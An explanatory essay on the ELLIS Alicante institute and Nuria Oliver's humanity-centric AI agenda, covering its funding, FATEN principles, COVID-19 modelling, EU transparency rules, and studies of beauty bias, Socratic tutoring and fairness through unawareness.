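# ELLIS Alicante and Nuria Oliver's case for humanity-centric AI

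## What ELLIS Alicante is and what it means by humanity-centric AI

ELLIS Alicante is a small non-profit research foundation in Alicante, Spain. Its researchers study how artificial intelligence and people affect each other. The computer scientist Nuria Oliver co-founded and directs it. The foundation is a unit of ELLIS, the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems, a network that European scientists founded in 2018 to make the continent a leader in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data. Unlike most ELLIS units, it does not belong to an existing university or research centre. An early ELLIS Alicante brochure, *The Institute of Human(ity)-centric AI (IHCAI)*, describes it as the only unit that started from scratch.

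### History and size

Sources differ on when the foundation began. ELLIS Alicante (2020) announced its creation on 25 May 2020, the day Oliver and Ximo Puig, then president of the Valencian region, presented the founding act by videoconference. The foundation's 2025 accounts give the same date, but ELLIS (2025), in a profile of the unit, gives June 2020. Under the Valencian law published in Spain's official gazette (BOE, 1999), a foundation acquires legal personality only when the regional register enters its founding deed, so June is most likely when the foundation was registered.

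Forty founders each gave 1,000 euros. Alicante then had the only ELLIS unit in Spain, and some older descriptions still call it that. Spain now has three units, of which Alicante's was the first, according to ELLIS Alicante's *ELLIS consolida su papel como red de paneuropea de excelencia en investigación* (2026). The ELLIS network has grown to 42 units and two larger institutes in 17 countries, with 1,942 members, according to ELLIS's *Annual Report 2025*.

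The unit remains small. ELLIS Alicante's *Annual Report 2025* lists 11 doctoral students, 4 postdoctoral researchers and 21 associated researchers, nearly all of the last group with posts elsewhere. The 11 students were not all there at once, since three left in September and two others arrived in November. The group produced 29 scientific publications in 2025, and its first four doctoral students defended their theses. Its income from its own activities was about €771,000, roughly half of the €1.5 million a year that the Valencian government pledged when the unit was founded.

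Oliver came to the institute from industry. She studied telecommunications engineering in Madrid and completed a doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2000, with a thesis on statistical models of how people behave, alone and with each other. She worked on human-computer interfaces at Microsoft Research until 2007, then led research at the telecoms company Telefónica, where she used the mobile phone as a sensor of human activity. In 2017 she became director of data science research at Vodafone, and in 2019 she launched the bid that brought an ELLIS unit to Alicante, her home town. Modelling human behaviour from data, the subject of her thesis, is one of the institute's main research areas, and her doctoral supervisor, Alex "Sandy" Pentland, sits on its scientific advisory board.

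### What "humanity" adds to "human-centric"

The foundation is also called the Institute for Human(ity)-Centric AI. "Human-centric" and "human-centred" are common terms in the field, and their definitions tend to start from the individual. IBM researchers, for example, use "human-centered" for systems that extend people's abilities without displacing them, and a 2019 European Union text refers to respect for fundamental rights and human dignity. The bracketed "ity" extends the term to society as a whole, including people who never use a given system but are affected by it. ELLIS comes closest to an official explanation, linking the name to a belief that AI can contribute to progress, which it defines as a better quality of life for all people and other living beings, while safeguarding the planet.

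That definition of progress is Oliver's own. To show how it can change a judgment, Oliver (2025), in *Inteligencia artificial y derechos digitales*, imagines an AI system that makes a warehouse run more efficiently and satisfies the company that bought it. She doubts that anyone should call this progress if the gain depends on excessive surveillance of the staff, huge amounts of drinking water and electricity, and less secure jobs. A designer who looked only at whether the system served its user well could miss all of this.

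The institute also calls its work "AI for social good", which reflects the same concern. The term covers AI research and applications chosen for their public benefit, such as forecasting epidemics, responding to natural disasters or building fair credit models that bring more people into the financial system.

It is less clear that the word "humanity" adds much meaning of its own. The letterhead of the 2025 accounts still has "Human(ity) Centric", and so does a July press release (ELLIS Alicante, 2026), though the release presents the name as a nickname. The website's current description of the institute uses "human-centric" throughout. An early recruitment notice derives the institute's name from its research on "human-centric Artificial Intelligence", as if "human" and "humanity" were interchangeable. Neither word appears in the general aims in the foundation's statutes, which are excellent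 AI research, a prominent place for Europe in the field, and a positive economic and social impact on the region, partly through research that complements the interests of industry.

So the suffix is closer to a motto than to a technical term. The definition of progress behind it has more content because it specifies whose losses count, though not how much they count. Oliver gives no rule for weighing a warehouse's lower prices against its water use, and her standard covers all people, all living things and the planet, whose interests will often conflict.

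The institute divides its research into AI that understands people, by modelling their behaviour individually and in large groups; AI that interacts with them, for example through chatbots and personal assistants; and AI that they can trust, which covers discrimination, privacy, opacity and manipulation. The annual report also describes a vision in which open, fundamental research leads to practical applications that bring economic and social benefits. This is the bare outline of a theory of change, an account of how an organisation expects its activities to produce the effects it wants.

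### The FATEN principles

Oliver sums up what society should demand of AI systems in an acronym, FATEN. She does not present it as a new theory. Oliver (2023), in *Ethical, responsible artificial intelligence for the common good*, describes it as a way to group most of the principles that governments, professional bodies and international organisations had already published, and as an extension of the four classic principles of medical ethics. Most of the letters stand for more than one thing:

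- **F** is for fairness. AI systems should not discriminate. They can do so because of biased training data, a poor choice of algorithm or a biased reading of the results.
- **A** is for autonomy, the freedom to choose one's own thoughts and actions, which Oliver sees under threat from systems that model people's personalities and influence them without their noticing. It is also for accountability, meaning clarity about who answers for the consequences of an algorithm's decision, and for augmentation: AI should complement human intelligence and not replace it.
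- **T** is for trust, which in her account requires competence, reliability (competence sustained over time), and honesty and transparency. Transparency is also an item in its own right. A system has it when a person without expert knowledge can easily observe and understand it.
- **E** is for "bEneficence", with the capital in the second place, which means maximising the positive impact of AI with sustainability, diversity and truthfulness. It is also for equity and, in the 2025 version, for education.
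- **N** is for non-maleficence: minimising harm through prudence, security, reliability, reproducible results and the protection of privacy.

Oliver's list of forerunners includes the European Commission's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI, which an independent expert group wrote in 2019. "Trustworthy AI" has since become the standard European policy term. The guidelines define it as AI that is lawful, ethical and robust, and they turn this definition into seven requirements. FATEN covers all seven with different emphases.

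| EU requirement | Nearest items in FATEN | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Autonomy, augmentation | The guidelines require ways for a person to oversee a system and override it. Oliver stresses freedom from hidden influence. |
| Technical robustness and safety | Non-maleficence, reliability | Little. The guidelines add fallback plans for when a system fails. |
| Privacy and data governance | Non-maleficence, equity | Oliver also asks who should own and control data in the first place. |
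| Transparency | Transparency | Little. Both include telling people when they are dealing with a machine. |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Fairness, diversity (under beneficence) | The guidelines add accessibility for people with disabilities. Oliver adds varied recommendations, against "filter bubbles". |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Beneficence | The guidelines make this one condition among seven. Oliver makes it something to maximise. |
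| Accountability | Accountability | The guidelines include audits and redress. Oliver calls for independent audits, but outside the acronym. |

Her additions fall almost entirely under the letter E. The expert group's first draft, from December 2018, included a principle of beneficence, or "do good", which the final version dropped. The remaining principles set limits on AI: respect for autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. The introduction to the guidelines does commit AI to the common good and to human welfare, so the contrast with Oliver is only partial. But a harmless, accurate and well-documented system that benefits nobody in particular could plausibly pass all seven requirements, though it would fail a demand to maximise positive impact.

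Equity and education differ from the rest of the list in another way, since no developer could build them into a product. By equity Oliver means the distribution of data and power, while equal treatment by an algorithm falls under F. A few American and Chinese companies hold much of the world's data on human behaviour, and she wants new models of data ownership, management and regulation so that more of it can serve public ends. She concedes that "ownership" is hard to define for something intangible that anyone can copy at almost no cost, and this is the least developed part of the list. Education, for her, runs from computational and critical thinking in the first year of primary school to training for public servants and politicians. It aims to narrow the gap between those who know what to do with data and everyone else. Both equity and education place demands on governments and economies,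 and they show better than the institute's name what "humanity-centric" includes that "human-centric" might leave out.

FATEN is less useful than the guidelines for judging a particular system, because the guidelines include a list of assessment questions and require developers to document trade-offs between requirements. Such trade-offs are common. For example, an auditor usually needs data on applicants' ethnicity to check whether a hiring algorithm discriminates by ethnicity, but protecting applicants' privacy is a reason not to collect it. FATEN includes both fairness and privacy but does not rank them. Oliver relies on institutions for some of these judgments, including external ethics committees, data stewards inside organisations, and local partners who know the society in which a project will operate.

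### An objection to the term itself

Olivia Guest, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University, thinks the vocabulary of human-centred AI is confused. Guest (2025), in *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?*, defines AI as any relationship between people and technology in which an artefact appears to perform some human cognitive labour. Under this definition, an abacus can be AI, and so can an alarm clock, which replaced the "knocker-upper" who went round waking labourers. All AI is then human-centred, because it all depends on the cognition of users, programmers and the people who produce and label the data, so the term cannot distinguish good systems from bad ones.

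Guest asks whether a technology enhances human labour, replaces it without much harm, or displaces it, by which she means that people lose skills while the work of others is hidden. The effect can depend on the user. For example, a calculator saves time for an adult who can already add, but it stops a child from learning to. Guest classifies large language models used for essay writing, image generators used in place of artists and chatbots used for companionship as displacement in every case. In its strongest form, her objection is that the label is harmful as well as empty. Companies, universities and regulators can all attach it to systems that deskill their users and rely on badly paid labour, and the word "human" makes both facts harder to see.

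Guest mentions neither Oliver nor ELLIS Alicante, and the charge that the term is empty does not fully apply to them. Guest takes "centred" to mean that people are involved. Oliver uses "human-centric" to ask whom a system benefits, and a system can involve people and only harm them. Her warehouse example shows that a system can fail her standard, at least in principle.

Oliver and Guest largely agree about displacement. Oliver warns that people who hand too many decisions to AI may lose critical thinking, empathy and even their command of language, and the second and third meanings she gives to A would rule out much of what Guest objects to. They disagree about whether a chatbot can ever be acceptable. The institute is building a Socratic tutor that asks students questions, and its annual report describes plans to compare the tutor with ordinary chatbots and traditional teaching on reasoning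 and retention. That comparison seems the right way to settle the disagreement, and it fits Guest's own advice to judge each relationship case by case better than her blanket verdict on chatbots does.

Guest objects to research that uses psychological methods on AI models as if the models had a psychology. This objection applies more strongly to the institute's work, because the institute tests models for a human bias, the tendency to credit attractive people with unrelated virtues. The institute can answer the objection by drawing conclusions only about the models' outputs. If a model rates someone as more trustworthy in a more flattering photograph, that is a problem for the person regardless of what happens inside the model.

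Guest's examples of hidden labour include the low-paid workers, many in the Global South, who label data and refine the output of chatbots. Oliver worries about insecure work in warehouses that use AI, but neither her 2023 nor her 2025 account of FATEN mentions the people whose work goes into making AI. These workers are rarely the users for whom "human-centric" systems are designed, but they are part of humanity, so an institute that takes the term "humanity-centric" seriously has reason to include them.

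## Why Oliver says AI research should serve social good, and how the institute tries to bring that about

In an essay for Communications of the ACM, Oliver writes that concern about the effects of AI was her main reason for leaving industry to build up the institute. That essay and ELLIS Alicante's *Research Excellence in AI*, a web page about the institute's work, together contain an argument in five steps:

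1. Humanity needs AI to deal with problems such as climate change, an ageing population and the spread of chronic disease.
2. The benefits will not reach everyone automatically. Millions of people could miss out, and some changes could be for the worse, unless people work to prevent it.
3. Technology companies in North America and China do most AI research, mainly for commercial reasons.
4. The direction of AI is a choice, and innovation should mean a better life for everyone, a view Oliver also put forward in El País in 2023.
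5. Someone therefore has to do research in the public interest, independently of those companies.

The essay says that people need technology, and AI in particular, "to survive as a species". The institute's evidence supports a weaker claim. ELLIS Alicante's *2025 Annual Report* cites a study which found that AI could help with 134 of the 169 targets in the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals and could hinder 59, so some targets must be on both lists. A tool can also help with a goal that people could reach without it. Cutting emissions, for instance, depends largely on laws and on building equipment that engineers already know how to design. The rest of Oliver's argument only requires AI to be useful, which is much easier to defend.

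Companies dominate the building of large AI systems, which takes a great deal of money and computing power, but plenty of published research still comes from elsewhere. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that companies produced nearly 90% of the notable AI models of 2024. American organisations made 40 of these models, Chinese ones 15 and European ones 3. Universities remained the main source of highly cited papers. The institute describes a "critical gap" in independent work on discrimination, manipulation, privacy and the concentration of power. The gap is probably widest where researchers would need a company's internal data.

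Commercial research can also bring large public benefits. The US National Hurricane Center, which has used AI models since June 2025, counts one from Google DeepMind among its best tools. The model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier models, according to AFP's report *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*. Better warnings help people who have never paid Google anything. Oliver can accept this and still argue for independent research. Accurate storm forecasts do not harm Google's business, but a study showing that a recommendation system manipulates its users would harm the company that runs it, and an outsider is more likely to publish one. Her case is therefore stronger for studies of harm than for useful applications, which companies with far larger budgets may deliver sooner.

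### Who decides what is good

Ben Green, who studies the politics of algorithms, criticised the term "social good" in *"Good" Isn't Good Enough* (2019). He argued that computer scientists who want to do good rarely define it, relying instead on vague intuitions about which parts of society are good or bad. This hides political choices, because people disagree about which problems matter and what would solve them. Green also criticised the habit of making small technical improvements wherever possible. He compared it to a "greedy algorithm", which always takes the best next step, regardless of where it leads.

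In her essay, Oliver lists detecting crime hotspots in cities among the positive uses of data she has explored. A city council may expect such a project to make streets safer, while someone who lives in a hotspot may expect more police stops and may think the money should have gone to housing or youth clubs. Calling the project "social good" assumes the council is right without arguing for it. Oliver defines progress as a better life for all, but this does little to resolve the disagreement, since both sides can appeal to it.

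The best reply to Green is that researchers can bring the political choices into the open and leave them to elected politicians. Oliver's COVID-19 team did some of this. One of its programs proposed several packages of restrictions, from mild ones with many infections to strict ones with few. In *How Valencia crushed Covid with AI*, the journalist Willem Marx (2021) reports team member Francisco Escolano's view that politicians have to decide which social and economic harms are acceptable. Even so, the team had already chosen what to count, since it used a single measure of how strict the rules were to represent all the harm they caused. Green wants researchers to defend such choices openly, and Oliver could agree to that without giving up anything important.

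### How the institute expects to have an effect

ELLIS Alicante publishes a vision, a mission and a list of goals but does not explain how one step leads to the next, so the theory of change given here is a reconstruction. Corresponsables' *Nuria Oliver* (2022) lists the institute's aims as research, training young scientists, and outreach and "thought leadership". Oliver also advises governments. In rough outline, researchers who do not answer to AI companies would study how AI affects people and publish their findings. Their students would take the methods and values into other jobs, the public would learn enough to demand better systems, and officials would use the findings to make decisions and write rules. Products and laws would then improve, and so would people's lives.

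The institute makes its papers, code and datasets freely available, so companies and regulators can act on the findings, though nothing obliges them to. ELLIS Alicante's audited accounts for 2025 set two targets, one for the share of publications in top-ranked outlets and one for the number of active projects, and the institute met both. The accounts also have an entry for the number of people who benefited from the work, with a planned figure of zero and a result of "undetermined". The institute is measuring its output and not its effects, which is understandable because basic research often has no identifiable users.

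The institute's training of researchers is easier to trace. Two of the four people who defended doctoral theses in 2025 stayed on as postdoctoral researchers. *Generalitat Valenciana*, ELLIS Alicante's web page about its main funder, gives higher figures for doctoral students trained, "over 20" in one place and "11+" in another. It will take years to find out whether graduates carry the institute's approach into companies and ministries.

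The institute's public education work included more than 130 media appearances and 45 guest presentations in 2025, according to its annual report. Oliver and her colleagues clearly reach an audience, but these figures don't measure whether anyone understands AI better or uses it differently as a result. Advice to governments is the most direct of the four channels and has the best evidence of an effect.

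### Who pays

The accounts record €747,653 in grants and donations for 2025:

| Source | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Valencian government | €370,330 | 49.5% |
| Intel | €141,471 | 18.9% |
| Fundación Banco Sabadell, a bank's foundation | €103,628 | 13.9% |
| European Commission, through the research project ELIAS | €103,018 | 13.8% |
| Other private donors | €29,206 | 3.9% |

None of the institute's main funders is a company with leading AI models, so the institute has the kind of independence that Oliver's argument requires. It is much less independent of the Valencian government, whose grant for 2025 was €380,000, about a quarter of the annual sum it had pledged. The government approved the grant only in November and had not paid it by the end of December. The grant was also about €40,000 less than the institute had expected, and the institute had to limit some planned activities.

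The relationship predates the foundation. The government promised money for an ELLIS unit in its 2019 AI strategy, which, according to Marx, it developed in consultation with Oliver. Governments often consult experts who later receive public money, and there is no sign of anything improper. But an institute that depends so heavily on one government is badly placed to criticise that government's use of AI, and has a reason to flatter it. On its web page about the funder, ELLIS Alicante claims that Valencian money has attracted more than €38 million, "a 25x multiplier effect". That is roughly the total budget of two European projects, each with 34 participating organisations. The institute's own share is about €1 million, as it acknowledges on another page.

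The institute's private funding raises smaller questions about its independence. Intel's contributions are "unrestricted" research gifts, according to the accounts, though each is for a named project. A bank's foundation funds doctoral grants at the institute, which studies why some people get loans and others do not. Neither arrangement is evidence of influence, and the institute says it has conflict-of-interest policies, an independent board and outside auditors. Its sponsorship scheme is harder to reconcile with independence. For €500,000 in the first year and €200,000 a year after that, a "platinum" partner gets the option of a board seat and "influence in shaping research directions". The annual report lists no private sponsor above the gold level, so the institute may never have had a platinum partner.

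### COVID-19 in Valencia

In March 2020 Oliver offered her help to the Valencian government, which appointed her its first commissioner for AI. She recruited more than 20 scientists, who worked with officials in the president's office until April 2022. Oliver (2022), in *Data Science for Social Good*, lists members from five universities and a health research foundation. The scientists used their own institutions' resources, according to INIT, a research institute at one of the universities. ELLIS Alicante did not exist when the work began. Its publicity now credits the team's models to "ELLIS Alicante researchers", but Oliver seems to have been the only one of them on the team, so the work is better evidence for her methods than for the institute.

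Spain's statistics office gave the team anonymous counts of people moving between areas, obtained from the three largest mobile phone operators. The team also had figures for cases, hospital admissions, intensive care and deaths in each of the region's 24 health departments, and it looked for signs of infection in waste water. An online survey covered people's contacts, health, work and state of mind, and received more than 470,000 responses from Spain.

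Some of these data were useful without any forecasting. The phone records showed that 88% of the population stayed in their home area on working days between 16 March and 27 April 2020. The survey covered topics for which no official statistics existed. About half of the respondents said they would be unable to quarantine effectively, most often because they shared a home.

The team built several kinds of model:

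- A SEIR model divides the population into people who are susceptible, exposed, infectious or removed (recovered or dead) and calculates how many pass from one group to the next. The team used it to estimate how many infections the official count had missed, which was about 90% at the start of the pandemic.
- An agent-based model simulated contacts between about five million individual inhabitants. The team could then compare policies, and found that contact tracing at 40% efficiency would reduce cases considerably.
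- A neural-network model had one part that learned from the course of the epidemic and another that learned from the restrictions in force. It combined the two to forecast new cases, and the team ran it daily from the end of December 2020.
- Other models predicted hospital admissions and intensive-care occupancy in each health department about five days ahead.

Marx reports that health managers moved staff and equipment to where the models predicted demand. In December 2020 the health department used the team's data to persuade a judge to approve a curfew and restaurant closures. The next month, when hospitals were worried about intensive-care beds, the neural-network model forecast the peak of the third wave. It correctly predicted the day cases would start to fall, and its total was within one percentage point of the real figure. The hospitals had time to add capacity, and the government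 brought back distancing rules.

This is good evidence that the work influenced decisions. Much of it comes from Ana Berenguer, who oversaw policy analysis in the president's office. She was not neutral, since she had supported Oliver from the start, but she had firsthand knowledge, and she also recalls that the government's epidemiologists were "extremely skeptical" at first.

The evidence that the work reduced illness or saved lives is much weaker. In early November 2020 the region had the fewest recorded infections per head in Spain. By late January it had one of the highest rates in Europe. Daily infections had risen from 1,450 to more than 8,000 in a month, and there were six times as many daily deaths. A more contagious variant had arrived, and the authorities were unprepared for it. We can't attribute the good or bad figures to the team without comparing the region with similar ones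 that had no such team. Phone data may also have been less valuable than Oliver believed. *The limits of human mobility traces to predict the spread of COVID-19* (2023) tested the data in Austria, France, Italy and Spain, and found that past movements did not consistently help to predict cases and deaths.

The team also entered the Pandemic Response Challenge, a competition run by the non-profit XPRIZE. Entrants had to forecast cases in 236 countries and regions and then prescribe restrictions, choosing from almost eight million possible combinations each day. *Open Data Science to Fight COVID-19*, by Lozano, Garibo-i-Orts and colleagues, calls the team's prescriptions "Pareto-optimal", meaning that no alternative would lower the number of cases without making the rules stricter. The program picked ten such plans and let the user choose between them. The team won first place and $250,000,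 according to XPRIZE's *Pandemic Response Challenge*. The $500,000 in the institute's publicity was the value of the whole competition. Only the forecasting half of the entry has a record of real use. The prescriptions were hypothetical, and the team could not check them against real outcomes, as Information Age's *Pandemics analytics and politics* points out.

### The EU's transparency rules for AI models

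Oliver's other main contribution to policy was helping to draft the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, the EU AI Act's term for models that can do many different tasks, such as large language models. The Act requires the companies that provide these models to document them, and the code explains how to comply. In September 2024 the European Commission chose Oliver to lead the drafting of the code's transparency rules, as ELLIS Alicante (2024) announced. She co-chaired a working group that also dealt with copyright. The Commission published the code on 10 July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is only for the most advanced models.

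Under the Transparency chapter, a provider fills in a standard form for each model and keeps it up to date. The form covers the model's size, design, licence and intended uses. It also records how the provider trained the model, where the data came from and how the provider selected them, and how much computing power and energy the training used. Businesses that build products on the model receive some of this information, and the Commission's AI Office can request the rest.

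*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the requirements stifle innovation, and no large Chinese developer is on the list.

Companies that have not signed must still obey the AI Act, but they must prove their compliance another way. The Act's duties for new general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

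It is hard to tell how much Oliver shaped the chapter, because around 1,400 experts contributed to the code and the Act had already fixed the main duties. The Open Data Institute (ODI), a British non-profit that commented on three drafts, complains that the last round of consultation gave most weight to the companies that make the models. It welcomes the chapter but considers it too weak, because open text boxes let a company describe its training data in a few vague sentences. The ODI also wanted more detail on the workers who label the data, whom Oliver's accounts of FATEN leave out.

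Its most serious criticism is that providers do not have to publish the form. A few organisations, including the AI platform Hugging Face, published it, but the code only encourages signatories to consider doing so. Regulators and business customers can therefore learn a good deal about a model that its ordinary users cannot, which falls short of the transparency that FATEN requires.

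## What the three research areas study and what they have found

### AI that understands us

The first area covers modelling behaviour, which the COVID-19 team did for a whole region. It also covers the biases in human judgment and whether AI systems reproduce them.

The bias the institute has studied most is the attractiveness halo effect, the tendency to credit attractive people with unrelated good qualities, such as intelligence. Psychologists have documented it since the 1970s and have linked good looks to higher salaries, better chances of being hired and more lenient court sentences.

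In *Beauty and the Bias*, Gulati, D'Incà and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI models do the same. They used seven multimodal language models, which accept pictures as well as text, and photographs of 462 people with neutral expressions and identical clothes. Each photograph had a second version with a beauty filter from a popular selfie app. At least 25 people had rated each picture for an earlier study, and the filter raised the attractiveness rating of 96% of the faces and lowered none. Because each person appears in both versions, differences between people can't explain a change in a model's answers.

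The researchers showed each model one photograph at a time and had it choose between two descriptions, such as "confident" and "insecure". The 91 pairs covered jobs, traits and conditions such as wealth. The order of the options can affect a model's answer, so they put each question in four orders and ran each version three times, for a total of about seven million questions.

On average, the filter changed the answers by a statistically significant amount for 83.8% of the pairs (the paper's abstract gives 86.2%). For the 33 pairs that set a good trait against a bad one, the figure was 92.6%, and the change favoured the filtered face in all but four cases across the seven models. The filter affected judgments of women more than those of men in every model. In five of the seven, it also made the answers depend more on whether the face was a man's or a woman's.

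These percentages count how many pairs showed a change, not how large the change was, and with this many photographs a small shift can be statistically significant. Gulati and colleagues mention that such filters also make people look younger, so the models may partly have been responding to apparent age. The models also had no option to decline to judge a stranger's character from a photograph, though declining would often be the right answer.

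All seven models were open and had between 4 and 13 billion parameters, which was small even in 2025. The licence for the photographs forbids sending them to commercial services, so the study covers none of the leading commercial models. An employer who wants to know whether a current model prefers good-looking applicants would have to run the test on that model.

Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2025), in *When Algorithms Play Favorites*, looked for the same bias in image generation. They had Stable Diffusion 2.1 generate 13,200 faces from short prompts that gave a race, a gender and usually a trait, for example a "trustworthy" Asian woman. The institute's annual report gives the number as 12,000, probably because it leaves out 1,200 faces whose prompts named no trait. The researchers compared the faces using CLIP, a model that turns pictures into lists of numbers, with similar pictures getting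 similar lists. Faces from prompts with a good trait tended to resemble the "attractive" faces, while those from prompts with a bad trait tended to resemble the "unattractive" ones. The pattern was strong for Asian and Black women and inconsistent for White people.

The team also ran the faces through three programs that classify gender. InsightFace classified 94.6% of the "attractive" women as women, but only 73.0% of the "unattractive" ones. DeepFace was almost perfect on men but classified only 11.7% of the "unhappy" women correctly. FairFace scored above 90% for every group, so a company could avoid much of the problem by choosing a better program.

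The faces were labelled "attractive" or "unattractive" according to the prompts used to generate them, and nobody rated the pictures themselves. The "correct" gender also came from the prompt, so if the generator draws a woman who looks like a man, the mistake can be counted against the classifier. The "unattractive" women tended to look older and wear no make-up, and earlier research found that gender classifiers rely heavily on make-up around the eyes and lips. The errors may therefore have more to do with make-up than with beauty. The effect on a woman whom an automated identity check fails to recognise is the same either way, but if make-up is the cause, developers would need training pictures of more women without it.

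*Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (Doh, Gulati and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, added 13,200 faces from a newer generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, and a second method of comparing faces, taken from face recognition. The link between attractiveness and good traits appeared in both generators and with both methods, so a quirk of CLIP can't be the whole explanation. The newer generator also had a bias that the older one lacked. When the prompt named no trait, its women looked more like the "attractive" faces and its men more like the "unattractive" ones, at least by CLIP's measure. In the older generator, faces of both sexes had leaned towards "unattractive".

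The paper concludes that newer models impose narrower standards of beauty, which is a lot to infer from two versions of one product. Its significance tests are also easy to pass, because each compares tens of thousands of distances between pairs drawn from the same few hundred faces.

### AI that interacts with us

The main project in the second area is Maike, the institute's Socratic tutor and the subject of Lucile Favero's doctoral research. A Socratic tutor asks questions about a student's writing and leaves the student to find the missing evidence or the weak step in the argument, whereas an ordinary chatbot will write the essay on request.

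To do this, a program first has to work out what the student is arguing. In 2025 Favero and her colleagues tested how well small, open language models can divide a text into the parts of an argument, identify each part and judge its quality. Small models can run on a school's own computers, so students' work doesn't have to go to an outside company.

The program then has to ask a useful question. Suppose a student argues that a town should close its library because few people visit it. A good question would be whether the figures include people who borrow books online, while asking the student to define "library" would not help. Favero's team won a competition on generating critical questions about argumentative texts at ACL 2025, a leading conference on language processing. Its entry used language models to write questions and then choose among them.

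Winning shows that the system can write good questions by the competition's standards, but not that students learn from them, since a student can ignore a good question or get tired of being asked. ELLIS Alicante's planned trial should help settle this by measuring engagement, critical thinking, reasoning and retention. The comparison between Maike and ordinary chatbots matters most, because students already use those chatbots. The fairest test would come weeks later, without help from AI.

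Of the three areas, this one has reported the fewest findings so far. The 2025 annual report contains no results from learners, so there is no evidence yet that Maike helps anyone learn. The institute also ran a user study on how a chatbot's communication style affects how people interact with it, but the report doesn't include the findings.

### AI that we trust

The annual report lists nine projects in the third area, including a new one on AI safety, and three in the other two areas combined. Much of the third area's work concerns algorithmic fairness, the study of whether automated decisions treat people unjustly and how to correct this.

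One of the oldest ideas in that field is fairness through unawareness. Suppose a bank uses a model to predict whether applicants will repay a loan, based on ordinary information *x*, such as income, and a protected attribute *a*, such as gender. This is an "aware" model, f(*x*, *a*). An "unaware" model, f(*x*), uses only the ordinary information, so two applicants who differ only in gender get the same score.

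In an invented example, a bank has records of 200 past borrowers, 100 from group A and 100 from group B. Besides their group, it knows only their income. It approves a loan when the model's estimated chance of repayment is above 50%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High income: repaid | 27 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Middle income: repaid | 24 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| Low income: repaid | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
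| Approved by the aware model, f(*x*, *a*) | 70 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Approved by the unaware model, f(*x*) | 70 of 100 | 70 of 100 |

The models disagree only about the 40 middle-income people in group B. The aware model rejects them all because exactly half repaid, and approval requires a rate above 50%. The unaware model approves all 80 middle-income borrowers because 44 of them, or 55%, repaid. Either decision is right for 20 of the 40, so both models are right about 146 of the 200 people, or 73%. But under the aware model, the groups' approval rates differ by 40 percentage points, while their repayment rates differ by only four (57% against 53%).

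*Be Intentional About Fairness!* (Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2025) uses the term model multiplicity for this situation, in which several models have nearly the same accuracy on the same task. Multiplicity weakens the common defence that a discriminatory model is the most accurate one available. The models are not necessarily equally attractive to the bank, however, because accuracy counts a bad loan and a wrongly rejected customer as equal mistakes, and a bank usually loses more on the bad loan.

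Höltgen and Oliver (2025), in *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity*, tested how often this happens in real data. They trained aware and unaware models on two sets of US census data, each covering more than a million people, and on records of about 69,000 people from a Swiss study of employment programmes. The models predicted income or employment, and the protected attributes were sex, race and citizenship. Leaving out the attribute never lowered accuracy by as much as 1%, and sometimes raised it. The gap between the groups' rates of favourable predictions shrank by 15% to 80%, with a reduction of around 20% for race.

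Part of the explanation is logistic regression, a common method that adds up points for each input and converts the total into a probability along an S-shaped curve. If sex is one of the inputs, the model may deduct the same number of points from every woman. Because the curve is steepest in the middle, a deduction that lowers a probability of 95% to 90% lowers one of 68% to 50%. The deduction most affects women near the cut-off, where it can change the decision.

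Höltgen and Oliver demonstrate this with a model that predicts who in New York earns at least $50,000, using only education and sex. To get a favourable prediction, a man needed an associate's degree (a two-year college qualification) and a woman needed a master's. Removing sex as an input reduced accuracy from 70.0% to 69.9%. The share of men with a favourable prediction fell from 48% to 39%, and the share of women rose from 21% to 45%, partly because more of the women had advanced degrees.

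The unaware model slightly overestimates women's incomes at the cut-off. That error would help a woman applying for a loan, but it could hurt her if an agency used the same prediction to decide who needs financial support. Whether unawareness is fair therefore depends on what the decision-maker does with the prediction.

Austria's employment service developed a system that sorts job seekers by their risk of long-term unemployment and offers costly training only to the medium-risk group. Its published model deducted points for being a woman, and it put 5% of women and 3% of men in the highest-risk group. The system caused a public controversy, and the service had still not put it into use by 2025. Höltgen and Oliver built an approximation with Swiss data. In one version, 8.3% of women and 3.9% of men fell into the highest-risk group. Leaving out gender changed these figures to 6.1% and 4.5%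 and barely affected the model's ability to rank people by risk.

Unawareness achieves less when other data can stand in for *a*, but it can still narrow gaps. The standard objection to unawareness is that such stand-ins exist. Part-time work and long career breaks, for instance, can reveal a good deal about a person's gender. Höltgen and Oliver accept this, and say that unawareness is not enough to guarantee fairness. But the gaps still shrank in their income models, which kept occupation, working hours and marital status as inputs.

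Ignoring a protected attribute can also discard information that would help everyone. *Protecting the Protected Group* (2019) constructs a lending case in which the same financial record means different things in different groups. A bank that can't see the group can't tell good borrowers from bad ones, so it stops lending, which leaves both groups and the bank worse off. Höltgen and Oliver found nothing like this in their data, but they acknowledge that the benefits of using a protected attribute may outweigh the harms in some medical settings. They recommend building models with and without the attribute where possible, and using the attribute only with a clear justification.

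That advice is sensible and easy to follow. But the study didn't compare unawareness with methods designed to reduce disparities, such as adjusting the cut-off, so we don't know whether it is the best option.

### How chatbots respond to people in crisis

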